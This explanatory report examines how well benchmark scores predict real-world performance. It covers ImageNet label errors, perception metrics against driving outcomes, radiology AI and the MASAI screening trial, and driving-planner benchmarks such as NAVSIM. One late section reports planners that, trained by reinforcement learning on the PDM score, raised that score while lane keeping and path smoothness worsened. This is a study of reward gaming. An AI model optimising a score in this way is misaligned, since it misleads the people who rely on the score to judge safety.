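Wrong labels make the level of ImageNet scores harder to interpret. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators chose another label at least as often as ImageNet's own for nearly 40% of the pictures. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reviews relabelling studies and estimates that about 20% of labels are wrong in the validation set, which researchers normally use for testing. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) relabelled pictures, allowing several labels for each, and found that ImageNet's errors carry over into the test sets built from it. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) relabelled 625 of the classes and found no correct label for about 5% of the pictures. The estimates differ partly because some pictures, such as one of a desk with a laptop on it, have more than one defensible label.

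If 20% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that recognised everything correctly would score at most about 80% unless it reproduced the annotators' mistakes. Classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels could have learned to do this, but systems trained on other data could not. Rankings may therefore be less reliable between these two kinds of system than they were among Recht's classifiers.

Benchmark builders often respond to saturation by collecting the pictures that current systems get wrong, which also concentrates the labeling errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult pictures, about half of them from ImageNet. Of the ImageNet pictures it could check, 32% had no correct label. A much lower rate in the original dataset can produce a share this high. If 5% of pictures have no correct label, and classifiers fail on all of those and on a tenth of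 the rest, then 34% of the failures will have no correct label. Slow progress on a "hard" benchmark could therefore mean that vision systems have stalled, or that many of the remaining pictures have no correct label.

### Why average accuracy does not give a car's failure rate

A driverless car sees the same object many times as it approaches. Suppose its detector misses an object in 1% of frames and processes ten frames a second. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the object for a full second is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 10⁻²⁰. If they are perfectly correlated, so that the detector misses the object in all ten frames or in none, the chance is 1%.

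Real detectors fall somewhere in between. We can model this by assuming that the chance of a miss depends only on whether the detector missed the object in the previous frame:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Miss rate per frame | Chance of missing all ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1% | 10 to the minus 20 |
| 50% | 1% | 1 in 51,000 |
| 90% | 1% | 1 in 258 |
| 100% (perfectly correlated) | 1% | 1 in 100 |

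Average precision does not distinguish these cases, because it pools the frames and ignores their order. If an engineer knows only that the chance in the first column lies between 50% and 90%, the rate of one-second misses is uncertain by a factor of about 200, or 7.6 doublings. METR estimated a 20-month doubling time for Tesla's software, and at that rate 7.6 doublings would take nearly 13 years. Even when the score improves, the long gaps may remain, because an update could halve the miss rate by removing only brief flickers.

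There are good reasons to expect misses to be correlated from frame to frame. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a car's perception is safe, treats errors caused by rain as independent between frames. Errors caused by a reflective car surface are not independent, because the surface is still there in the next frame. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) shows a car in KITTI that a detector lost for three consecutive frames. This was probably because the car was distant and its black surface absorbed the pulses of the lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) also expects errors in estimated distance to persist, and treats independence as the most optimistic assumption.

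The length of a gap in detection matters because other software fills in short gaps. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. Its tracker, which remembers objects between frames, drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. At a 1% miss rate, fourteen misses in a row are practically impossible if misses are independent, but the chance is about 1 in 400 if a miss follows a miss 90% of the time. The simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) are consistent with this. Raising the detection rate for the vehicle ahead prevented more collisions only up to a rate of about 75%, and a car with a low detection rate could still avoid a crash if the gaps were short.

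Engineers face the same problem when they combine sensors. If a camera and a lidar each miss an object with probability p, they both miss it with probability p squared only if their failures are independent, as *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a target of one dangerous perception error in a billion hours, and calculates that nearly independent sensors would reduce the number of test examples needed from about a billion to about 100,000. A company that wants to claim this reduction needs evidence of how often the sensors fail together, which separate scores for the camera and the lidar don't measure.

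### Weighting errors by their consequences

Whether a single missed frame matters depends on what was in it. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, note that a detector that always reports a phantom car directly ahead gets about the same mAP as one that reports it 30 metres behind. They propose scoring detectors by how much their mistakes change the decisions of the planner, the software that chooses the car's path.

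They trained a planner on nuScenes to predict where a car would go, given the objects around it. Its output is a map of probabilities for the car's position at each moment over the next few seconds. They ran it once with the true objects and once with the detector's, and added up the differences:

PKL = sum over future moments of D(positions given true objects, positions given detected objects)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A perfect detector therefore has a PKL of zero. When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene, PKL rose more if the vehicles were close or fast, while NDS stayed about the same.

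Online workers also judged which of two sets of detection errors looked more dangerous, in 75 scenes where PKL and NDS disagreed. They agreed with PKL's ranking 79% of the time. This shows that PKL matches common sense better than NDS where the two metrics disagree, though some workers misunderstood the task and none saw what a car would have done.

*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) applied PKL to all entries in a nuScenes contest and found that it broadly agreed with mAP, but that the two diverged in dense traffic, at intersections and at higher speeds. For one leading detector, PKL worsened tenfold, from 0.13 when the car was stationary to 1.35 when it was barely moving, while mAP went from 0.49 to 0.51. A forecaster who extrapolates an average over all scenes would miss this difference, and a fleet that moves from quiet suburbs to busy junctions would make more of the serious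 errors.

PKL depends on its planner, and an error can be serious without changing the planned path. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore measures how errors change the planner's internal costs, and gives cases in which phantom objects changed those costs greatly but barely changed PKL. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) weights errors by how hard a car would have to brake or swerve. Its measure for missed objects correlates at no more than 0.41 with established measures of danger, so researchers who agree that errors need weighting can still disagree about which are worst. *EPSM* (2025) combines the severity of object and lane errors in one score, but warns that this score cannot guarantee that a vehicle is safe.

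Detection scores can also fail to reflect improvements. In *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025) gave a planner the true positions of all objects but delivered them late. The planner's score in simulated driving fell as the delay grew, while mAP stayed at 100. With a delay of half a second, a car moving at 15 metres a second is 7.5 metres from its reported position. Faster chips could therefore make a company's cars drive better without any visible change in mAP.

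### Do detection scores predict driving?

Schreier and colleagues tested the link directly. They put 16 detectors into the same driving software, ran each on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator, and compared the detection scores with the results. Their driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report similar correlations from their own earlier simulations. They add a score, NDS-USC, that rewards boxes which fully cover the object and do not place it too far away. The table gives correlations without their signs, so 1 would be a perfect relationship:

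| Detection measure | Driving score, Schreier and colleagues | Collisions, Schreier and colleagues | Collision rate, Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision (mAP) | 0.805 | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| Average precision, nearer objects weighted more | Below 0.805 | 0.955 | – |
| Average change in planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 | – |
| NDS-USC | – | – | 0.925 |

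Ordinary detection scores did better here than the criticism of them might suggest. The measure based on changes in the planned path, which is similar to PKL, did worse than average precision. But the ranking of the measures is uncertain. With 16 detectors, a standard 95% interval around the correlation of 0.852 runs from about 0.62 to 0.95. The 16 were also only eight designs, each tested halfway through training and at the end. Including half-trained detectors widens the range of quality, which tends to raise correlations.

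The evidence is much weaker for the comparison product teams usually make, between one version of a detector and a slightly better one. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detector on low-resolution and high-resolution images and fed both results to driving software. In one frame, the detector missed a bus in the low-resolution image but found it in the high-resolution one. The software then wrongly placed the bus in the car's path and braked hard unnecessarily.

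Of the upgrades that changed decision quality, between 34% and 62% made it worse, depending on the dataset and driving program. On the 850 nuScenes scenes tested, sharper images affected the braking decision in only 2,893 of 34,149 frames, and made it worse in 47% of those. The overall improvement was 1.1%, with an interval from −18% to +17%. In a smaller set of scenes, the detection score and decision quality moved in opposite directions in 25% to 51% of the frames where both changed.

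These results are compatible with the high correlations in CARLA. A much better detector can improve driving on average over many routes even if a modest upgrade helps in some frames and hurts in others. However, Cong and Luong judged single decisions and could not establish that these predict the outcomes of whole drives. In 70 simulated continuations where the upgrade changed the safety result, the single decision correctly predicted the direction of the change 57% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

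A driving system's detection score can fall while its planned paths become safer. Liao and colleagues retrained SparseDrive, which learns detection and planning together, to give more weight to the side of each object that faces the car. Its detection score (NDS) fell from 52.43 to 51.46, while the collision rate of its planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. A team that chose between the two versions by NDS would have released the one with the higher collision rate.

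When scores for seeing and driving move in the same direction, the ratio between the changes can vary. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained a planner called TransFuser to imitate the internal image features of a large pretrained vision model. Its score for labelling the road scene rose by 2.7 points, and its score for planned drives rose by 5.4. When they used a vision model with random settings instead, the labelling score fell by 5.7 points and the driving score by only 1.6. A forecaster who applied the first result's ratio of about two driving points per labelling point would have predicted a fall in the driving score of about 11 points.

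## Reading medical images: test accuracy and the forecast about radiologists

In 2015, an ImageNet winner's error rate fell below a well-prepared person's 5.1% for the first time. A year later Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind that result, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." According to a trainee radiologist's 2024 essay in The New Republic, he said this because he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten and that there were already plenty of radiologists.

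Hinton did not name a measure or a threshold. "Do better" could mean that AI would score higher on stored scans, that patients would fare better if AI read their scans, or that hospitals would need fewer radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, thinks Hinton had the expertise to predict that AI would take over diagnosis, but that his advice to stop training radiologists depended on much that he did not know. The advice also required a longer forecast, because American radiologists train for about ten years after college. A student who began medical school in 2016 would be finishing about now.

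Hinton has since revised both the date and the claim. In 2023 he expected AI to match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that in 2025 he said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In Big Technology's June 2026 interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he recalled predicting that radiologists would no longer be reading scans by about 2021, and called this a bad prediction. The prediction he recalled differs from the one he made in 2016, since AI could outscore radiologists while they continued to read every scan.

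### Sensitivity, specificity and the area under the curve

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. An AI system typically gives each scan a score, and its users choose a cutoff above which a scan counts as suspicious. A lower cutoff catches more disease but also flags more healthy people.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy people flagged, at every possible cutoff. The area under this curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen scan with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

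Suppose a system with an AUC of 0.95 screens 100,000 women, of whom 0.5%, or 500, have breast cancer. If the scores of women with and without cancer follow bell curves of equal width, the system could work at any of these cutoffs:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | Healthy women flagged | False alarms per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 450 | 14,700 | 33 |
| 80% | 93% | 400 | 6,800 | 17 |
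| 56% | 98.5% | 280 | 1,500 | 5 |

At the first cutoff, only 3% of the women flagged have cancer. If half the women had cancer, as in some test sets, 86% of those flagged would have it, with the same system and cutoff. The AUC is the same in both cases because it does not depend on how common the disease is.

A forecaster could also overestimate how close a system with an AUC of 0.95 is to a finished product. Under the same assumptions, raising the AUC to 0.984 would increase sensitivity at the strictest cutoff from 56% to about 80%. The system would find 120 more of the 500 cancers without more false alarms.

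### From stored scans to working clinics

AI did better than radiologists on some individual findings well within five years. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that CheXNet, a 2017 system trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists.

Systems that read medical images often lost accuracy when researchers tested them on data from other hospitals, as ImageNet classifiers did on new pictures. Mousa reports drops of up to 20 percentage points. Other hospitals may use different scanners or record cases differently, and developers tend to leave blurry scans and ambiguous diagnoses out of their training data. Of the systems with a reported number of test sites in 2024, 38% had been tested on data from a single hospital.

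Good test results may not carry over to practice even when a doctor makes the final decision, as an earlier technology showed. In trials in the 1990s, radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) more accurately with software that marked suspicious areas. US regulators approved this software in 1998, and the government later paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010, radiologists used it for about 74% of the country's mammograms.

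Researchers analysed 430,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002 at 43 clinics, seven of which adopted the software. Doctors at those seven performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer than before. Mousa suggests that doctors rely on software more in daily practice than in experiments. Even in a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the computer's marks found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group without the marks found 68% on the same films. The difference was largest for cancers that the software had missed, probably because the absence of a mark reassured doctors.

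The human baseline is also uncertain. In one study of 27 mammogram readers, accuracy on a standard test had almost no correlation with accuracy on real patients. An AI system that beats radiologists on a test may therefore be beating a score that is a poor measure of how well they do at work.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on newer AI comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast-cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

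The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next round, or within two years if the screening was the woman's last. Some of these cancers were already present at screening and others grew later, so the rate is a proxy for missed cancers, but a much closer one than a score on stored images.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
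|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, which corresponds to interval cancers in about 82 women with AI and 93 without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. It did meet its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not much worse, which the researchers had defined as a rate less than 20% higher. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have a good chance of confirming a 12% reduction.

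The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from the extra cancers that radiologists found at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. This makes it less likely that the improvement came only from harmless growths. According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), earlier analyses found that AI reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44% and increased cancer detection by 29%.

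In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial tested AI as an assistant. It could not show whether AI alone does better than a radiologist.

Driving has no comparable trial, partly because severe crashes are so rare. Interval cancers are common enough to count among 100,000 women, and doctors can check the software's work before it harms anyone. Follow-up in a screening trial also reveals many of the cancers that everyone missed, whereas a human takeover in a car hides what would have happened. But follow-up takes time. The MASAI results appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined the trial, so the software tested may already be out of date.

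### General models on hard cases

General-purpose AI models accept any kind of image, so researchers can test them on more of what radiologists see. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) used 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, each with one clear diagnosis. Four radiologists, four trainees and five models each gave one diagnosis per case, and partly correct answers earned half credit. The radiologists averaged 83% and the trainees 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

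Three months later the team tested Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on the same cases. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reports that it scored 51% in one run through a web interface and an average of 57% over three runs through a programming interface. But the original study's breakdown by scan type puts trainees at between 53% and 58%, which averages to 56%, not 45%. If the breakdown is right, Gemini scored below trainees through the web interface and barely above them through the programming interface. The evidence that AI improved rapidly is stronger than the evidence for when it overtook trainees.

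The second version of the test, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases, and its scoring takes confidence into account. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains that a confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Suppose two models each diagnose 60% of cases correctly with full confidence. If one gives confident wrong answers to the rest and the other answers "I don't know", the first gets 20% of the available points and the second gets 60%.

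Human experts had a confidence-weighted score of 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. By accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the experts. A forecaster could conclude from the same 200 cases that AI has almost caught up or that it is still 23% behind. The confidence-weighted score is the better guide to whether AI could work unsupervised, because a doctor can take over a case that the model declines but may never see a confident mistake.

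Scores also depend on the choice of cases. AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 59% on 95 questions from a radiology conference, which was comparable to expert radiologists. On RadLE, OpenAI's newer o3 scored 23%, far below the experts.

Some radiology exams hardly test whether a model can interpret images. On questions from Japan's radiology board exam, o3 scored 67% without the images and 72% with them, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*. *ABRA* (2026) separates interpreting images from the rest of the work by having models operate a radiologist's image viewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on every annotation task when another tool gave it the correct findings, but on only 2% when it had to find the abnormalities itself. The best model succeeded on 25% without being given the findings.

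Specialised models may do better. Harrison.ai claims in *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5, a Radiology Foundation Model* (2026) that its system scored 86.5 on a UK radiology exam with an average pass mark of 73.2, and that no other model it tested passed. On an older exam format, another version of the system passed 24.3% of the papers. Both results come from the company's own tests.

### Radiologists' jobs and their use of AI

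The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open positions, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Mousa gives a lower pay figure for 2025, $520,000, still 48% above the 2015 average. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.

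These figures rule out a collapse in demand, but they do not show that AI increased it. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage would have raised demand for scans anyway. Hinton's forecast may have worsened the shortage, because the trainee in The New Republic knows people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI in some form, and says more than 700 radiology AI systems have US clearance. But in a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun trying out or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

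### Why the forecast missed

AI outperforms radiologists at detecting some findings, as Hinton predicted, but it has yet to outperform them across the range of scans they read. His advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. An online forum thread, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, puts the ten-year deadline for his forecast at November 2026.

One reason is that most AI products perform a single task on one type of scan, such as detecting lung nodules on a chest CT. Mousa notes that about 60% of them deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of US scans. A radiologist would need dozens of products to cover a day's work. General models could remove this obstacle, but the RadLE 2.0 and *ABRA* results suggest that they are not yet reliable enough.

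Regulation and liability limit the use of even the systems that work well. The US public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, claims that AI could already replace many radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this. His claim is stronger for breast screening, where the MASAI trial found that one radiologist with AI could often do the work of two, than for the varied cases that general models still get wrong.

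The other explanations concern jobs rather than accuracy. Hinton told Big Technology that he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to people. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, staff radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans and advising other doctors. Radiologists who work remotely probably spend much more of the day interpreting images, so AI could replace a larger part of their work.

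Hinton now also thinks that cheaper readings lead doctors to order more scans. Something similar happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT within a year, but no radiologists lost their jobs. In the United States, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

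Even modest growth in scanning can cancel a large saving in reading time. Radiologists spend 36% of their time reading scans. If AI halved that, the same number of scans would take 18% less radiologist time. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If the rest of radiologists' work grew at the same rate, hospitals would need about 2.5% more radiologist time than before.

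## Driving planners scored on recorded and simulated drives

Recorded drives are harder to reuse as tests than stored scans, which stay the same whichever system reads them. If a car steers left where the recorded car went straight, its cameras should show something different a second later, and the recording does not contain those images. Anyone who tests driving software offline, meaning without a car on the road, has to decide what happens once the software departs from the recording.

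These tests score the planner. It receives a description of the road, the traffic and the route, or in newer systems the camera images themselves, and proposes a series of positions for the car over the next few seconds. A controller then works out the steering and acceleration needed to follow that plan. Researchers score planners offline in three main ways:

| Method | What happens in the test | What the test leaves out |
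|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human path | A program measures how far the planned positions are from where the human driver went | Whether the plan is safe |
| Short roll-out, as in NAVSIM | A simulated car follows one plan for four seconds while other road users repeat their recorded movements | Later plans and other people's reactions |
| Closed-loop simulation, as in nuPlan | The planner makes new plans as the simulated car moves | Anything the simulator gets wrong about traffic or sensors |

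Distance scores and short roll-outs are both open-loop tests, because the planner never has to respond to the results of its own plan. Distance is the easiest to compute, but it counts any departure from the human's path as error. A plan that keeps to its lane when the human changed lanes may be 3.5 metres off and still be safe, while a plan within half a metre of the human's path may hit a cyclist.

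### Open-loop winners that drove badly

In 2023, researchers found that a planner could do well on distance scores with almost no information about its surroundings. One team gave a simple neural network only the car's current motion, and its predictions of the human driver's path were competitive on nuScenes, the collection of driving scenes also used to test detectors. This is possible because most cars usually continue their current motion.

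Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, extended this finding to nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. They built PDM-Open, a small network that knows the car's recent motion and the centre line of its route, but nothing about other traffic. They compared it with more elaborate planners on 1,118 scenarios. The open-loop score is based on distance and heading errors over eight seconds. The closed-loop scores come from 15-second simulations and depend on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. All of them run from 0 to 100:

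| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, traffic repeats the recording | Closed-loop, traffic reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver, a learned planner | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN, a learned planner | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM, a rule for following the car ahead | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 variants of IDM's plan and picks the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
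| The human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score, which measures how closely a planner's output matches a recorded human drive, but it was among the worst drivers in simulation. IDM, a rule more than twenty years old, drove better than every learned planner. PDM-Open drove poorly because its small errors built up. Half a second into a simulation, it was already extrapolating from its own mistakes, and in one example it eventually left the road. IDM sometimes chose a different lane from the human, which ruined its open-loop score but did not harm its simulated driving.

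A planner's open-loop score can rise without any change in how the car drives. Dauner and colleagues built PDM-Hybrid by adding a network to PDM-Closed that corrected only the positions more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller never used those positions, so the car performed exactly the same manoeuvres, but the planner's open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84. A forecaster who relied on that score would have wrongly recorded a large gain in driving ability.

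Closed-loop scores are proxies too. nuPlan gives the planner the exact position of everything, so it does not test perception. Cars that repeat their recorded movements ignore the planner's car and can drive into it, while cars that react are unrealistically passive. Even the human driver's recorded path scored only 80 among reacting cars.

### The PDM score

Closed-loop simulation from camera images is slow and needs convincing artificial pictures. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a compromise, a benchmark that uses real recorded images but judges a plan by its simulated consequences instead of its distance from the human's path. The planner sees the scene once and proposes four seconds of driving. A controller then steers a simulated car along the plan, and a program computes the Predictive Driver Model (PDM) score:

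PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a stationary object and 0 if it causes any other collision.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the road and 0 if it leaves it.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what PDM-Closed could safely cover.
- TTC (time to collision) penalises near misses.
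- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within set limits.

A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress and does everything else right scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 0.92. If the car leaves the road, the score is 0. A car that stays parked when it could have driven scores 7/12, or 0.58. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to averages over many scenes, because the score multiplies penalties scene by scene. A forecaster therefore cannot extrapolate the five parts separately and multiply the results.

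The usable part of NAVSIM's scale is narrow. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the main test set, a network given only the car's own motion scores 0.664 and human drivers score 0.9455. The best planner tested in the paper reached 0.949. *Driving on Registers* (2026) had already reported 94.6 out of 100 in January. A forecast that planners would match humans on this score would have come true in 2026, and the benchmark has little room left for measuring further progress.

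NAVSIM's second version leaves planners more room to improve. It adds penalties for driving in the wrong direction and running red lights, and it scores lane keeping. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that a planner is excused for breaking a rule if the human driver broke it in the same scene. A second stage tests the planner from artificially shifted positions and gives more weight to those near where its first plan ended. On a hard set of scenes, Zhu and colleagues measured scores of 0.26 to 0.31 for planners that score around 0.9 on the first version. Scores from the two versions can't be combined into one trend.

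### Does the PDM score predict closed-loop driving?

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for planners tested on both recorded drives (open-loop) and simulated ones (closed-loop). The closed-loop results came from Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Bench2Drive's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other violations.

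Across seven planners, distance from the human path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score. A perfect measure would give −1, since smaller errors should go with better driving. With only seven planners, −0.36 is statistically indistinguishable from no relationship. The PDM score tracked the driving score much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners (standard 95% interval about 0.5 to 0.98).

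The correlation is also weaker among the top planners, where forecasters most need it. It falls to 0.6 among the five with the highest PDM scores, and five planners are too few to establish even that. One of them, SafeDrive, had the best scores for collisions, road keeping and near misses. Its PDM score of 91.6 out of 100 was close to SparseDriveV2's 92.0, but in closed-loop driving SafeDrive scored 67 and SparseDriveV2 scored 89.

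Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's result to caution. A slightly slow planner loses perhaps 2% of its progress over four seconds, but on a full route it may miss a green light, have to wait, and run out of time. Bench2Drive multiplies the score by 0.7 for driving too slowly, while NAVSIM has no such penalty. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from how each benchmark's designers weighed caution against speed. The planners also differed in sensors and training data, and a single planner's driving score can vary by about five points between runs.

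### What happens when planners train on the score

Some developers use the PDM score as a reward in reinforcement learning, the situation Goodhart's law describes. Zhu and colleagues, at the University of North Texas and Toyota InfoTech Labs, examined whether higher scores still meant better driving.

The first test checked for bad driving that the PDM score ignores. Paths that followed the route were shifted sideways into lanes for oncoming traffic, without changing the speed. The comparison used 42 pairs of original and shifted paths in which both avoided collisions, stayed on the road and matched on progress, near misses and comfort. The shifted paths covered an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic, yet the mean difference in PDM score was 0.000019. The first version of NAVSIM records the direction of travel but gives it zero weight. If a violation set the score to zero, as it does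 in the second version, the difference would have been about 0.8.

Zhu and colleagues then compared released planners before and after reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive-2B and NoRD both trained with the PDM score as their reward:

| Measure | ReCogDrive-2B | NoRD |
|---|---|---|
| PDM score | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.738 → 0.846 |
| Lane keeping | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.813 → 0.827 |
| Driving direction | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.946 → 0.963 |
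| Jitter in planned heading, radians (lower is better) | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.99 → 0.78 |
| Largest gap between planned and driven path, metres (lower is better) | 0.58 → 0.89 | 0.74 → 0.75 |

ReCogDrive-2B's score rose by about 15% of the gap between the score of the network given only the car's own motion and that of a human, but its failure rate on the lane-keeping test also rose, from 14% of scenes to about 20%. A car fails this test if it stays more than half a metre from the centre line for two seconds outside an intersection. Some of these failures may be harmless, such as swinging wide around a parked van, but the planner also drove against traffic more often, and its planned paths became much more jagged.

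NoRD improved on nearly every measure, so training on a score does not have to make that score misleading. It started from a much lower score, and most of its gain came from plans that no longer crashed or left the road. The share of plans that did neither rose from 82% to 92%. NoRD also chooses from a fixed set of paths that humans have driven, which may have kept it from learning odd manoeuvres, though Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

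The comfort term did little to prevent the jagged plans. Only 0.14% of all scored plans failed it, so a sixth of the weighted average was nearly constant. The controller smooths out abrupt changes in a plan before the program scores comfort. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but in the simulated car it rose only from 0.88 to 1.20.

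This smoothing mattered more once planners had to replan. Zhu and colleagues ran closed-loop tests on 288 scenes in which an earlier planner had tended to fail. Each test lasted four seconds, with a new plan every half second. In one condition a controller followed the plan, as in NAVSIM. In the other, called playback, the car moved exactly to the planned positions. The table gives PDM scores before and after reinforcement learning:

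| Planner | With a controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |

For three of the four planners, training improved driving with a controller but worsened it with playback. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with a controller and rose from 26 to 111 with playback.

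Qwen-Drive's plans suggest how this happened. In an earlier playback run, 83% of its plans after training had the car slow down between half a second and one second ahead. But before the car reached that point, a new plan usually replaced the old one and set a higher speed. In one scene the car accelerated from 5 to 17 metres a second and left the road. When the researchers kept the first plan for the whole four seconds, switching to playback barely changed the score, so a test of single plans could not have revealed the problem.

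Real cars have controllers and cannot jump to a planned position, so playback is not the more realistic condition. The reversal therefore does not prove that reinforcement learning made these planners worse on the road, and Zhu and colleagues do not claim that their results carry over to real driving. But a gain that depends on one controller comes from the planner and controller together, so a company that put the same planner in a car with a different controller could not assume it would keep the gain.

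### Waymo's case for predictable progress

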